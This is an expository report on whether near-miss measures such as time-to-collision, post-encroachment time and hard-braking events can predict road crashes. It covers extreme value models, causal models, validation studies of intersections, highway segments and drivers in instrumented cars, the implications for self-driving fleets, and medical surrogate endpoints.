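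Even if the ratio of crashes to conflicts were stable, the two counts might not correlate closely, because crash counts vary by chance. Two junctions that each average one crash a year can record none and three in the same year. Early studies that found little correlation between the two counts are therefore weaker evidence against using conflicts to estimate crashes than they seem.

### Extreme value theory

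Hydrologists have a similar problem when they plan a dyke that must hold back a flood higher than any on record. They fit a curve to the highest water level from each year and use it to estimate the chance of a level that nobody has seen. The theory goes back to Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett, who showed in 1928 that the maximum of many independent values from almost any single source tends to follow one of three kinds of curve.

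Songchitruksa's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Innovative Non-Crash-Based Safety Estimation* (2004), applied the theory to road crashes. He and his supervisor, Andrew Tarko, published the work as a journal article in 2006. A major advantage of the method is that the analyst needs no crash records, from the site being studied or any other.

The theory is about maxima, but danger grows as TTC shrinks, so analysts reverse the sign and work with $z = -\text{TTC}$. A TTC of 2 seconds becomes −2, a TTC of half a second becomes −0.5, and a crash is $z \geq 0$. They divide the recording into blocks of, say, 15 minutes and keep the highest $z$ from each. The generalised extreme value distribution then gives the probability that the worst event in a block is no worse than $z$:

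$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The chance of a crash in a block is $1 - G(0)$.

The location, $\mu$, is the centre of the blocks' worst events. If it is −2.0 seconds, about 63% of blocks contain a TTC below 2 seconds. The scale, $\sigma$, measures how much the worst event varies from block to block. The shape, $\xi$, controls how fast the probability of more severe events falls towards contact. At a shape of zero the formula becomes $\exp\{-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma}\}$, and far out each further step of one $\sigma$ divides the remaining probability by about 2.7 without bringing it to zero. A positive shape makes the probability fall more slowly, while a negative shape makes it reach zero at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$.

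Take a location of −2.0 seconds and a scale of 0.4 seconds. Contact is then five scale units beyond the location, and the chance of a crash in one block is

$$\xi = 0: \quad 1 - \exp(-e^{-5}) \approx 0.0067$$

$$\xi = -0.1: \quad 1 - \exp(-0.5^{10}) \approx 0.00098$$

$$\xi = -0.2: \quad 1 - \exp(-0^{5}) = 0$$

With a shape of −0.2, the hard limit falls exactly at contact, so the modeled chance of a crash is zero. The next table converts these chances into crashes at one intersection over a year of daylight, or about 17,650 blocks of 15 minutes.

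| Shape | Crash chance per block | Expected crashes in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 303 |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 119 |
| −0.1 | 0.00098 | 17 |
| −0.15 | 0.000097 | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

All five rows describe an intersection with the same typical near misses. Someone watching it for a day could hardly tell them apart, because the curves differ mainly in their far tails, where there are few events or none. Every block helps to estimate the location and scale, but the shape depends mostly on a handful of the worst events. Errors in the shape also change the crash estimate more. With a shape of −0.1, moving the location by 0.1 seconds raises the crash chance from 0.00098 to 0.0016, while moving the shape by 0.1 either multiplies the original chance by seven or reduces it to zero.

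Errors of that size are normal. Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed intersections around Lafayette, Indiana, for eight hours each and fitted curves to the data from twelve of them. The standard error of the shape parameter ranged from 0.06 to 0.23 and was above 0.1 at seven intersections. The crash estimate was zero at six intersections, though five of those had crashes on record. At another, the estimate was 6.5 crashes in four years, with a 95% interval from 0 to 169. In 1996, Campbell and colleagues had also fitted extreme value curves to three measures of car-following, including TTC, and got a crash probability of zero from each.

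More data would narrow the intervals considerably. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that a few weeks of observation would give intervals about as narrow as those from three years of crash counts. The sample also has to be representative of the period the estimate covers. At one intersection, it rained during the afternoon rush hour and drivers left longer gaps, which probably contributed to one of the estimates of zero.

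The study used post-encroachment time (PET) instead of time-to-collision (TTC) because the method needs a clear boundary between near misses and crashes. PET shrinks continuously to zero, and at zero the vehicles touch. The study defined TTC as the value at the moment a driver starts to evade, and a TTC of half a second at that moment may or may not end in a crash. Later studies give TTC a clear boundary by using its lowest value during the encounter.

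### Blocks or thresholds

Keeping one event per block wastes data, since the two worst near misses of the day may fall in the same quarter of an hour. The alternative is to keep every event beyond a threshold $u$. For a high enough threshold, the excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape parameter, and the chance that one of these events is a crash is

$$\Pr(z \geq 0 \mid z > u) = \left[1 - \frac{\xi u}{\sigma_u}\right]^{-1/\xi}, \quad \sigma_u = \sigma + \xi(u - \mu)$$

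In the example with a shape of −0.1, a threshold of 1.5 seconds means $u = -1.5$ and $\sigma_u = 0.35$. Each block has about 0.26 events with a time-to-collision below the threshold, and one in 270 of them is a crash. Multiplying the two gives 0.00098 crashes per block, as before.

The answers agree because the example assumes that the theory holds exactly. With real data, the analyst must choose a threshold. If it is too mild, ordinary driving gets into the sample and the theory no longer applies. Hardly any events are left if it is too strict. Near misses also come in clusters, for instance when traffic backs up, so they are not independent. The analyst must pick one event from each cluster, which is another judgement call. Songchitruksa and Tarko preferred blocks for this reason, and took up to three events from each block to discard less data. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from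 Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a threshold.

How much these choices matter is clear from two days of video of an intersection in Minsk. Borsos and colleagues studied cars turning left across oncoming traffic. They treated each encounter as a block, kept those with a minimum TTC below some cut-off, and fitted the generalised extreme value distribution:

| Cut-off | Encounters | Estimated shape | Near misses per crash |
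|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 31 | 1.10 | 14 |
| 4 s | 48 | 0.33 | 74 |
| 4.5 s | 76 | 0.24 | 101 |
| 5 s | 100 | 0.09 | 247 |

The 3.5-second row implies about one crash a day at a junction where five such crashes were recorded in eleven years. Borsos and colleagues then fitted the generalised Pareto distribution with a threshold of 4 seconds. It gave one crash per 5,885 near misses, whereas the block method had given one per 74 from the same number of encounters below the same cut-off. Much of the gap probably arises because the generalised Pareto curve, unlike the block curve, is designed for a sample with its mild end cut off.

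The threshold estimate is more believable, but it also depends on the shape parameter, which was estimated at −0.20 with a standard error of 0.12. If the scale parameter stays at its estimated value, a shape of 0 would mean one crash per 62 near misses, and a shape of −0.25 would mean no crashes.

### Sharing data between sites

Traffic changes through the day, so a single curve rarely fits a whole recording. Songchitruksa and Tarko let the curve's location depend on the number of short PETs in each 15-minute period. At every intersection, the curve was closer to contact in periods with more short PETs.

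Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, trace Bayesian versions to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2019 and 2020. These models treat sites as related, so data from junctions with hundreds of near misses help inform the estimate for a junction with ten. The analyst also specifies in advance which parameter values are plausible, then updates them with the data. This produces steadier estimates, but where extreme events are scarce, they are steadier largely because of the analyst's initial assumptions.

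In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) fitted one such model to 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. The distribution's location and scale can vary by site and with the vehicles' relative speed and distance, but all sites in a model share one shape. This is reasonable because no single site has enough extreme events to estimate its own shape, but it means the model can't be used to detect a junction whose tail has a different shape. They advise reading the result as a measure of risk extrapolated from near misses, not as a prediction of the number of crashes.

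A fleet operator might ask only whether risk has gone up, rather than estimate a crash count. This is easier, but the size of the estimated increase still depends on the shape. If an update moves the location from −2.0 to −1.9 seconds and nothing else changes, the crash chance rises by 28% at a shape of 0, by 63% at −0.1 and by about 150% at −0.15. An analyst who is unsure of the shape can therefore be sure that risk rose, but not by how much.

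### Causal models

Extreme value theory uses only how close each encounter came to a crash, not how the encounter came about. Davis and colleagues instead separate the initial conditions, such as the two road users' speeds and the gap between them, from the evasive action that follows. They propose measuring severity by the smallest evasive action that would prevent a crash under those conditions. This measure resembles DRAC but can also allow for reaction time and for braking by the vehicle ahead.

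Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s with 30 m between them, and the leader brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². The leader needs 33.3 m to stop, so the follower has 63.3 m in which to stop, and it travels 20 m of that each second before it brakes.

| Follower's reaction time | Distance left for braking | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 43.3 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 33.3 m | 6.0 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 23.3 m | 8.6 m/s² |

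The last figure is more than the 7 or 8 m/s² at which a car can brake, so a driver who reacted after one second and stopped in time would have crashed if they had taken two seconds to react. If drivers in this position take two seconds or longer to react one time in twenty, and otherwise brake hard enough, the situation has a 5% chance of ending in a crash.

Adding up over all the situations that occur gives the overall probability:

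$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_j P(U_j)\,P(x < x_j \mid U_j)$$

Here $U_j$ is the group of conditions that need an evasive action of at least $x_j$, and $x$ is the action that the driver takes. Conditions in which no action would prevent a crash form a last group, with a crash probability of 1. The crash-to-conflict ratio is now a result of the model, and it changes with how well drivers evade.

Near misses are a biased sample of these situations because they include only the ones that ended without a crash. Where the chance of a crash is 5%, there are 19 near misses for every crash, so each near miss represents slightly more than 0.05 crashes. Where the chance is 90%, each near miss represents nine crashes. Where no evasive action could have prevented a crash, there are no near misses to record, so those crashes have to be estimated another way.

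The method also needs to know how reaction times and braking vary, which is hard to learn from a few recordings. In 2018 Tarko proposed a model with fewer ingredients. It assumes that the chance that a driver still hasn't responded falls exponentially with time, at a rate that varies between conflicts according to a gamma distribution. Averaging over those rates gives a Lomax distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{delay} > t) = \left(1 + \frac{t}{\theta}\right)^{-k}$$

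If a near miss is any conflict with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, the delay is 1.5 seconds minus the TTC, and a crash is a delay of 1.5 seconds. Setting $\theta$ to 1.5 seconds makes the crash-to-conflict ratio $2^{-k}$. The analyst estimates $k$ from the delays in the recorded near misses. A $k$ of 10 means about one crash per 1,000 conflicts, and a $k$ of 12 means about one per 4,000.

The Lomax distribution is a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of $1/k$, which is always positive, so Tarko's model can never return a crash probability of zero. This is desirable because crashes do happen, but it comes from the choice of distribution, not from the near-miss data. When Tarko and Songchitruksa estimated the shape without requiring it to be positive, it was negative at eleven of the twelve Indiana intersections.

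### The continuity assumption

Extending a curve from near misses to crashes requires assuming that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) applies this assumption to the whole range of traffic, treating conflicts as extreme cases of ordinary interactions and collisions as the most extreme. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states that the process must be smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. According to Songchitruksa and Tarko, the factors that contribute to the crashes must also have been present while the near misses were being recorded.

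This is believable for much human driving. In the braking example, a half-second delay turns an uncomfortable stop into an emergency stop, and another half-second turns it into a crash. The driver makes the same mistake each time but corrects it later. Many crashes at junctions also begin with a misjudged gap, a mistake drivers often make without hitting anyone.

Crashes with no evasive action are harder to fit in. A driver who has fallen asleep may run into a stationary queue without touching the brakes. Attentive drivers who brake late for queues leave plenty of near misses behind them, while a driver who stays asleep on the way to the same queue leaves none. Campbell and colleagues saw the difficulty in 1996, and Davis and colleagues restated it as a mixture of two populations:

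$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{crash} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{crash} \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Suppose attentive driving produces one crash per 100,000 blocks, but in one block in 5,000 the driver doesn't respond at all, and 30% of those blocks end in a crash. The blocks with no response then add six crashes per 100,000 blocks. Nearly all the near misses come from attentive driving, so a curve fitted to them could be perfectly accurate for attentive drivers and still miss six out of seven crashes.

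A mixture can also raise the estimate. At one of the Indiana intersections, queues often backed up into the junction and produced very short PETs. The model estimated 387 crashes in four years, but the records showed seven. The model treated a one-second PET in a traffic jam the same as one behind someone running a red light, although the first is much less dangerous.

The objection to this assumption is much stronger for TTC in rear-end conflicts than for PET at junctions. A driver who runs a red light without noticing it usually misses the crossing traffic by luck, and the recording then contains a short PET although nobody evaded anything. Inattentive driving is therefore already in the junction data, and only timing separates the near misses from the crashes. This reasoning doesn't apply to the sleeping driver, who is in the same lane as the queue and will hit it unless someone acts.

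Inattention also varies in degree. Most drivers who look at a phone look up again, some after half a second and some after three, and those who look up late have near misses as well as crashes. Only drivers who never respond are missing from the near-miss record. Their absence matters more where they account for a larger share of crashes, and that share probably varies a lot between a city street and a freeway at night.

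As a partial remedy, Davis and colleagues suggest finding an observable variable that distinguishes the populations and letting the curve depend on it. Speed would probably separate the traffic jam from the red-light runner. Attention is harder to observe, because a trajectory recorded from the roadside contains no direct sign of it until the driver fails to brake.

A causal model can assign a separate probability to drivers who never respond. If 1% of drivers never brake in the example with the two cars, the chance of a crash rises from 5% to about 6%. Researchers can't estimate that 1% from near misses, so they have to get it from crash investigations or cameras inside cars. For a self-driving car, the equivalent figure would be the chance that the software never detects the obstacle.

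## Studies that compare near misses with crashes among human drivers

Researchers have compared near misses with crash records at intersections, along highways and among individual drivers. How well the two agree depends on how the near misses are used. They can be used to find a city's most dangerous junctions, to find a trucking company's most dangerous drivers, or to judge whether a change to a road layout or a car's software made crashes more or less common. People often cite evidence for one use as if it applied to the others.

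Reducing a near-miss measure doesn't necessarily reduce crashes, even if the measure predicts them. Suppose drivers who brake hard more often also crash more often, because both come from following too closely. A trucking company could then use hard braking to identify its riskier drivers. But if it docked their pay for every hard brake, some would start running yellow lights instead of stopping, and hard braking would fall while crashes did not. A measure that identifies dangerous places can also fail to identify dangerous drivers. A careful commuter who drives through a badly designed freeway merge every day may brake hard more often than a reckless driver who never uses it.

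### Intersections

The US Federal Highway Administration paid for one of the larger tests and published it as *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008). The agency's contractors had written software that finds conflicts in vehicle trajectories. Automatic video tracking wasn't yet good enough to supply the trajectories, so they used ones from traffic simulators. They modelled 83 intersections with traffic lights in British Columbia, simulated the morning peak hour five times at each, and counted conflicts with a TTC of up to 1.5 seconds. Then they compared the counts with at least three years of insurance claims.

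Intersections with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that both counts put the intersections in the same order. Daily traffic was more closely correlated with crashes, at 0.79. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a later summary, reports the same comparison as shares of the variation in crashes, with conflicts accounting for 41% and traffic volume for 68%.

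Busy intersections have more crashes and more near misses, so a harder test is whether near misses identify the intersections that have more crashes than their traffic would suggest. The contractors listed 20 such intersections using crashes and 12 using near misses. Only one was on both lists, whereas two lists of those lengths drawn at random from 83 intersections would share about three.

That looks damning, but the simulator deserves much of the blame:

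| Type | Simulated conflicts per hour | Share of conflicts | Crashes per year | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.6 | 20% |
| Rear-end | 53.1 | 94% | 25.8 | 68% |
| Lane change | 3.1 | 6% | 4.8 | 13% |

The simulated drivers almost never turned in front of oncoming traffic, although such turns caused a fifth of the real crashes. The contractors had added right-of-way rules to stop simulated cars from driving through each other, and those rules may have removed the crossing conflicts as well. Four commercial and academic simulators also produced very different numbers of conflicts for the morning peak at one intersection: 85, 271, 427 and 2,178.

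The comparison with traffic volume was also a little unfair, because the conflicts came from one simulated hour while the traffic figures covered the whole day. Daily traffic was 20 times the peak-hour figure at one intersection and 51 times at another. Later tests haven't settled the matter. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, describe practical experience with the software as limited and the results as conflicting.

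*Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared footage from six roadside cameras in Arizona with five years of crash reports. The average TTC of all vehicles had almost no correlation with crash rates (−0.014), while a measure of how quickly clusters of cars closed in on each other had a correlation of 0.31. Six cameras is a very small sample. Average TTC also isn't really a near-miss measure, because nearly all the vehicles in the average were in no danger. A count of very low TTC values might have correlated better with crashes.

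The extreme value estimates from Indiana, described above, are a more direct test because they came from real intersections. They predicted crashes at single sites poorly, partly because each site had so little video. Even allowing for that, the roadside evidence gives only modest support for ranking places by near misses, and a city that already has traffic counts should ask what near-miss data would add.

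### Hard braking on road segments

Cars that report their own speed let researchers study far more places than any camera project could. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, used hard-braking events from Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. The study covered about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, with 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years.

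Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, define hard braking as deceleration beyond 3 m/s². This is fairly mild, about the same braking that US traffic engineers assume when they calculate how long a yellow light should last. Many of the events must therefore be ordinary stops by drivers in no danger, although Arora and Li interpret each one as an evasive manoeuvre.

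The team fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts that vary more than pure chance would allow. For segment $s$, the expected number of crashes is

$$E[Y_s] = V_s L_s m \cdot \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log h_s + \dots)$$

Here $V_s$ is the yearly traffic, $L_s$ the length of the segment, $m$ the number of years and $h_s$ the number of hard-braking events per mile driven. The dots stand for road type, number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, curvature and whether the segment has a ramp. Because the formula includes traffic and length, it avoids a problem in the intersection studies, where a busy road could appear dangerous just because it was busy.

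The coefficient $\beta_1$ was positive and statistically significant in both states, but the sizes were very different. Assuming natural logarithms, they work out as follows:

| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on log hard-braking rate (standard error) | 0.23 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.007) |
| Crash rate if hard braking doubles | 17% higher | 1.4% higher |
| Crash rate if hard braking rises tenfold | 70% higher | 5% higher |
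| Crash rate if the segment has a ramp | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |

The Virginia result is useful, but the California one adds almost nothing to prediction once the other road features are known, and it is statistically significant mainly because there are 100,000 segments. Li and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest local traffic, infrastructure and driving habits as possible reasons, but they still call the relationship strong in both states.

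The researchers highlight a stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area where traffic from Interstate 880 merges onto Highway 101. It has had a crash about every six weeks for ten years, and hard braking there is more than 70 times the average for California freeways. However, the model's California coefficient implies that 70 times as much hard braking goes with only 9% more crashes. In the model, most of the merge's extra danger would come from its ramps. The example also shows little about whether hard braking can forecast crashes, because the team presents the stretch as one with a high crash rate and then reports its braking.

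Hard braking is certainly plentiful. Google's headline figure, 18 times, compares the number of road segments where at least one hard brake occurred with the number where a crash did. The ratio of events is much larger, and it depends on the road:

| Road | Hard-braking events per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Hard-braking events per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, local roads | 30,000 | 7.5 | about 4,000 |
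| California, freeways | 3,000 | 5.1 | about 600 |
| Virginia, local roads | 20,000 | 6.8 | about 2,900 |
| Virginia, freeways | 3,000 | 2.1 | about 1,400 |

On these averages, a car that switched from local roads to freeways in California would brake hard 90% less often but crash only a third less often. Any comparison of hard-braking rates between two periods or two groups of cars therefore has to cover the same kinds of road.

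The bigger limitation is timing. The hard-braking data come from September 2025, while the crashes go back ten years, so nearly all the crashes happened before the braking. The study shows that hard braking and crashes, both fairly stable features of a road, tend to go together. It doesn't test whether hard braking rises before crashes do, as a leading indicator must, or whether a change that reduced hard braking on a segment would also reduce crashes there. Arora and Li sensibly draw no conclusions about how risky a driver is apart from the road, because the data are totals for each segment.

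*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, an independent study of New Jersey interstates published in March 2026, better matched the periods of its braking and crash data. It used 8.5 million vehicle records and about 45,000 police-reported crashes, all from July to December 2024, and assigned both to one-mile road segments. Each additional harsh braking event on a segment was associated with about 1% more crashes. Harsh braking and crashes were both most common near toll plazas and complicated interchanges.

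The New Jersey threshold was 6 feet per second squared (1.8 m/s²), even gentler than Google's. The result also relates the number of hard-braking events to the number of crashes, so traffic could produce some of the association, as it did at the intersections. Even so, two separate research teams using different vehicles and thresholds found that places with more hard braking have more crashes. That claim seems fairly safe, at least for human drivers, although the size of the increase clearly varies from state to state.

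### Drivers in instrumented cars

Ranking drivers requires following the same people long enough to see both their near misses and their crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, did this with recordings from the 100-Car study. They counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, even at very low speed. A near-crash was any situation that needed a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. These definitions gave them 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes to analyse.

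For a driver with $n$ near-crashes, their regression gives

$$\text{expected crashes} = e^{-2.31 + 0.21n}$$

Each additional near-crash multiplies the expected number of crashes by $e^{0.21}$, or 1.23. The formula gives 0.10 crashes for a driver with no near-crashes, 0.28 for one with five and 0.81 for one with ten. Some of this probably reflects how far people drove, since those who drive more have more near-crashes and more crashes. Even so, near-crash counts would be a good predictor for an insurer.

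Guo and colleagues also compared crashes with near-crashes under different conditions. Across weather conditions, the near-crash count accounted for 99% of the variation in the crash count. This result is weaker than it looks, because people do most of their driving in clear weather, so clear weather has the most crashes, the most near-crashes and presumably the most trips in which nothing happened. A more informative test is whether the ratio of crashes to near-crashes stayed constant. The ratio differed significantly with traffic density, road surface and road alignment. It didn't differ significantly with weather, lighting, age or sex, though 68 crashes are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

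When a risk factor changes the ratio of near-crashes to crashes, near-crashes give a biased estimate of how dangerous it is. Suppose ordinary driving produces ten near-crashes for every crash, and drowsiness doubles the rate of near-crashes but multiplies the rate of crashes by six. The total rises from 11 events to 26. An analyst who pools near-crashes and crashes would conclude that drowsiness makes driving 2.4 times as risky, although the crash risk has risen sixfold.

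For every factor the researchers examined in the 100-Car data, the estimate from pooled events was lower than the estimate from crashes alone, but more precise. They therefore suggest treating pooled estimates as a lower bound. This is reasonable for the factors they checked, but the bias could go the other way for others.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies between studies. The 100-Car data had about 11 near-crashes per crash. SHRP2, a later US project, recorded about 3,400 drivers. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems to Understand Links* (2020) analysed a set of SHRP2 data with 6,881 near-crashes and 1,877 crashes, or fewer than four near-crashes per crash. The ratio is more likely lower because the SHRP2 team detected more minor contacts, such as tyres striking kerbs, than because drivers had become worse at avoiding collisions.

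### Knipling's objection

Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argues that near misses are a different kind of event from the crashes that hurt people. He is a truck safety consultant, and his immediate target was research that used near misses to judge how working hours affect truck drivers' safety. These studies record "safety-critical events", a mixture of hard braking, swerves, short times to collision and sometimes drifting out of lane. Knipling compared 915 such events with a national sample of truck crashes that caused injuries or deaths:

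| | Safety-critical events | Injury and fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver took no evasive action | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Oncoming vehicle crossed into the truck's path | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Truck driver asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |

A regulator who relied on counts of safety-critical events could wrongly conclude that tired drivers are safer. In one study that Knipling cites, these events were 1.9 times as likely when drivers appeared less tired. In another, event rates were lowest in the hours before dawn, when crashes caused by sleeping drivers are most common. Light traffic probably explains some of this, because drivers on empty roads don't have to brake for other vehicles.

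He finds similar differences between crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car data. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of the crashes but only 8% of the near-crashes. Across 54 triggering events, such as an object in the road, how often an event came before crashes correlated only weakly (0.18) with how often it came before near-crashes.

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a driver's reaction is part of what causes a crash. Guo and colleagues found that drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues argued that this didn't count against using near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes, because a reaction comes after the risk factors that start an event. Knipling replied that failing to react causes many crashes. By his count, missing or faulty reactions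 account for 65% of the known driver errors in the national truck crash study and 63% in its equivalent for all vehicles.

Each position makes sense for a different question. Near-crashes can help show whether using a phone gets drivers into trouble, even though whether they get out of it depends on something else. To predict how many crashes will happen, though, researchers mostly need to know how drivers react. Reactions also differ between crashes and near-crashes partly because of how near-crashes are defined. A near-crash requires somebody to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so a driver who never reacts can have one only if the other road user does the evading.

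Knipling and af Wåhlberg, in *The Heterogeneity Principle*, extend the argument to differences between minor and serious crashes, but some of their evidence supports the use of near misses. Rear-end collisions made up 54% of the 98 most severe crashes in SHRP2 but only 12% of the 597 mildest contacts, while road departures made up 12% of the severe crashes and 64% of the mild contacts. Near-miss data capture rear-end conflicts best. The 100-Car near-crashes may therefore have matched the study's crashes poorly partly because so many of those crashes were trivial, and they could match the more serious ones better.

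Knipling does accept that near misses can help predict which drivers will crash, though he suspects that a single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could explain most of the link. (The 100-Car figure of 0.21, which he calls a modest correlation, is the regression coefficient above, and an increase of 23% per near-crash isn't modest.) He also accepts matching one kind of near miss to one kind of crash, such as hard braking to rear-end collisions in traffic. For mixed data, he recommends first defining the crashes of interest and then weighting the near misses until their profile matches that of the crashes.

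Weighting has limits, though. In the truck data, only about 14 of the 915 events involved no evasive action. To match the share of crashes with no evasive action, each would have to count about 29 times, and the result for nearly half of all serious crashes would depend on those 14 events.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether safety-critical events were associated with crashes, and nobody had tested this properly for commercial truck drivers. In *The association between crashes and safety-critical events*, Cai, Yazdi and colleagues (2021) analyzed 1.4 billion location and speed records from 31,828 drivers and found that safety-critical events were associated with a higher risk of both crashes and injuries. The association held within each business unit and each type of driver, so it did not just reflect differences between, for example, local and long-distance work.

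This makes it hard to argue that near misses are unrelated to harmful crashes, but it doesn't resolve the objection about causes. Drivers who often brake hard may also be more likely to fall asleep at the wheel, perhaps because both go with long hours or carelessness. Hard braking would then predict crashes that it plays no part in. An employer could still use it to decide whom to retrain, but not to find out whether a new rest schedule was working.

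### Before and after a change

The direct way to test whether near misses can measure the effect of a change is to count both near misses and crashes before and after it. Engineers did this when they evaluated longer left-turn bays. Collisions fell by 56.2%, while an extreme value model fitted to near misses estimated a fall of 63.9%. That estimate is close enough to be useful to a road agency deciding whether to build more of these bays.

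Extreme value models could do this well despite such poor crash estimates in Indiana, likely in part because a before-and-after comparison needs only the ratio of two estimates. If the model overestimates crashes by half in both periods, the percentage change is still correct. The error doesn't cancel if the change being studied affects how often near misses turn into crashes, for instance by raising speeds.

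A weaker comparison involves right-turn lanes rebuilt to meet the cross street at about 70 degrees, which gives drivers a better view of pedestrians and traffic. Video from three rebuilt sites and one unchanged site in British Columbia showed that conflicts were considerably less severe after the work. *Safety Effect of Smart Right-Turn Design at Intersections* (Barua, 2018) describes safety benefits from the same kind of design in Austin. Both evaluations found improvements, but in different places. Austin also chose intersections with many crashes, and crash counts at such places tend to fall back towards the average even without changes to the road, so any before-and-after comparison of crashes has to correct for that.

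These results are thin support for using near misses to evaluate changes to the driver, which is the use that matters most to a fleet operator. Both changes were to road layout, and the population of human drivers stayed the same. Near misses could measure the effects of layout changes well and still fail when the driver changes.

### Deaths and serious injuries

None of the intersection, highway or 100-Car comparisons used deaths or serious injuries as a separate outcome. FHWA used insurance claims of every size, and Google used police-reported crashes of any severity. Of the 69 crashes that Knipling counts in the 100-Car data, only five caused injuries, and the police recorded seven of the other 64. Cai and colleagues came closest to measuring serious harm separately, because their truck study covered injuries as well as crashes.

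The omission matters because a minority of crashes causes most of the harm. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite a federal estimate that crashes that injure or kill someone make up 22% of US crashes but account for 91% of the total harm, including lost quality of life. The causes also change with severity. They cite an AAA Foundation estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3% of crashes without injuries, 8% of those with injuries and 15% of fatal ones. Even a near-miss measure that correlates perfectly with minor crashes could therefore be a poor predictor of deaths.

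Researchers could test this with existing data by rerunning the regression in Google's study on fatal crashes alone. About six in every thousand police-reported crashes in the US are fatal. If the same holds for the study's 1.7 million crashes, about 10,000 of them were fatal, which is more than enough for the analysis.

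## What changes when software is the driver

Nearly all the evidence linking near misses to crashes comes from human drivers. Using it to judge a self-driving fleet means assuming that about the same share of near misses ends in a crash whether a person or software is driving. This assumption is reasonable when comparing two groups of people, but doubtful when comparing people with software.

### The crash rate term by term

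A crash rate is a sum over the types of conflict, plus the crashes in which the driver never responds:

$$R = \sum_i c_i\,q_i + u$$

Here $R$ is crashes per million miles, $c_i$ is the number of conflicts of type $i$ per million miles, $q_i$ is the chance that evasion fails in such a conflict, and $u$ is the rate of crashes in which the driver makes no response. A near-miss count measures only the $c_i$. To estimate $R$ from that count, an analyst has to assume that the $q_i$ and $u$ are about the same for software as for people.

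Replacing the driver can change all of them. Software that keeps a longer gap and never looks at a phone should have fewer rear-end conflicts, but it may have just as many conflicts with drivers who run red lights. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the mix of crash types differs from that of human drivers. The chance that evasion fails could rise or fall. Software can start braking sooner than a person, but if it avoids most of the easy conflicts, other people will cause most of the remaining ones at short notice. Evasion also depends on the other road user, who may not expect a car to stop where a human driver would have kept going. For human drivers, $u$ covers falling asleep, while for software it covers undetected objects, and there is no reason for these to be equally common.

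The figures in the next table are invented, and for simplicity every conflict counts as a near miss. In this example, one conflict in 5,000 ends in a crash, whether a person or software is driving.

| Per million miles | Near misses | Crashes after failed evasion | Crashes with no response | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Software that rarely misses objects | 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
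| Software that misses more objects | 200 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Both kinds of software have 80% fewer near misses than the human drivers. But crashes fall by 55% with the software that rarely fails to detect objects and rise by 70% with the software that fails more often. The software crashes as often as the human drivers when undetected objects cause 0.16 crashes per million miles, or about one every 6 million miles. Extreme value theory can't be used to estimate the rate of these crashes, because its continuity assumption covers only crashes that develop out of near misses.

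The table makes human drivers look too safe because it leaves out crashes in which they don't respond. In the national truck data that Knipling used, 44% of the truck drivers took no evasive action. If the human drivers in the example had 0.5 such crashes per million miles, their total would be 0.7, and switching to the better software would cut crashes by 87%, a larger improvement than near misses would indicate.

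### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed two conditions for doing this:

$$\lambda_T(t; S, x) = \lambda_T(t; S), \qquad \lambda_T(t; S) \neq \lambda_T(t)$$

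Here $\lambda_T$ is the rate of the true endpoint, such as death, at time $t$, $S$ is the patient's record on the surrogate up to then, and $x$ is the treatment. The inequality only requires the surrogate to predict the outcome. The equation is much more demanding because it requires that, once we know a patient's surrogate record, the treatment they received adds no information about their risk.

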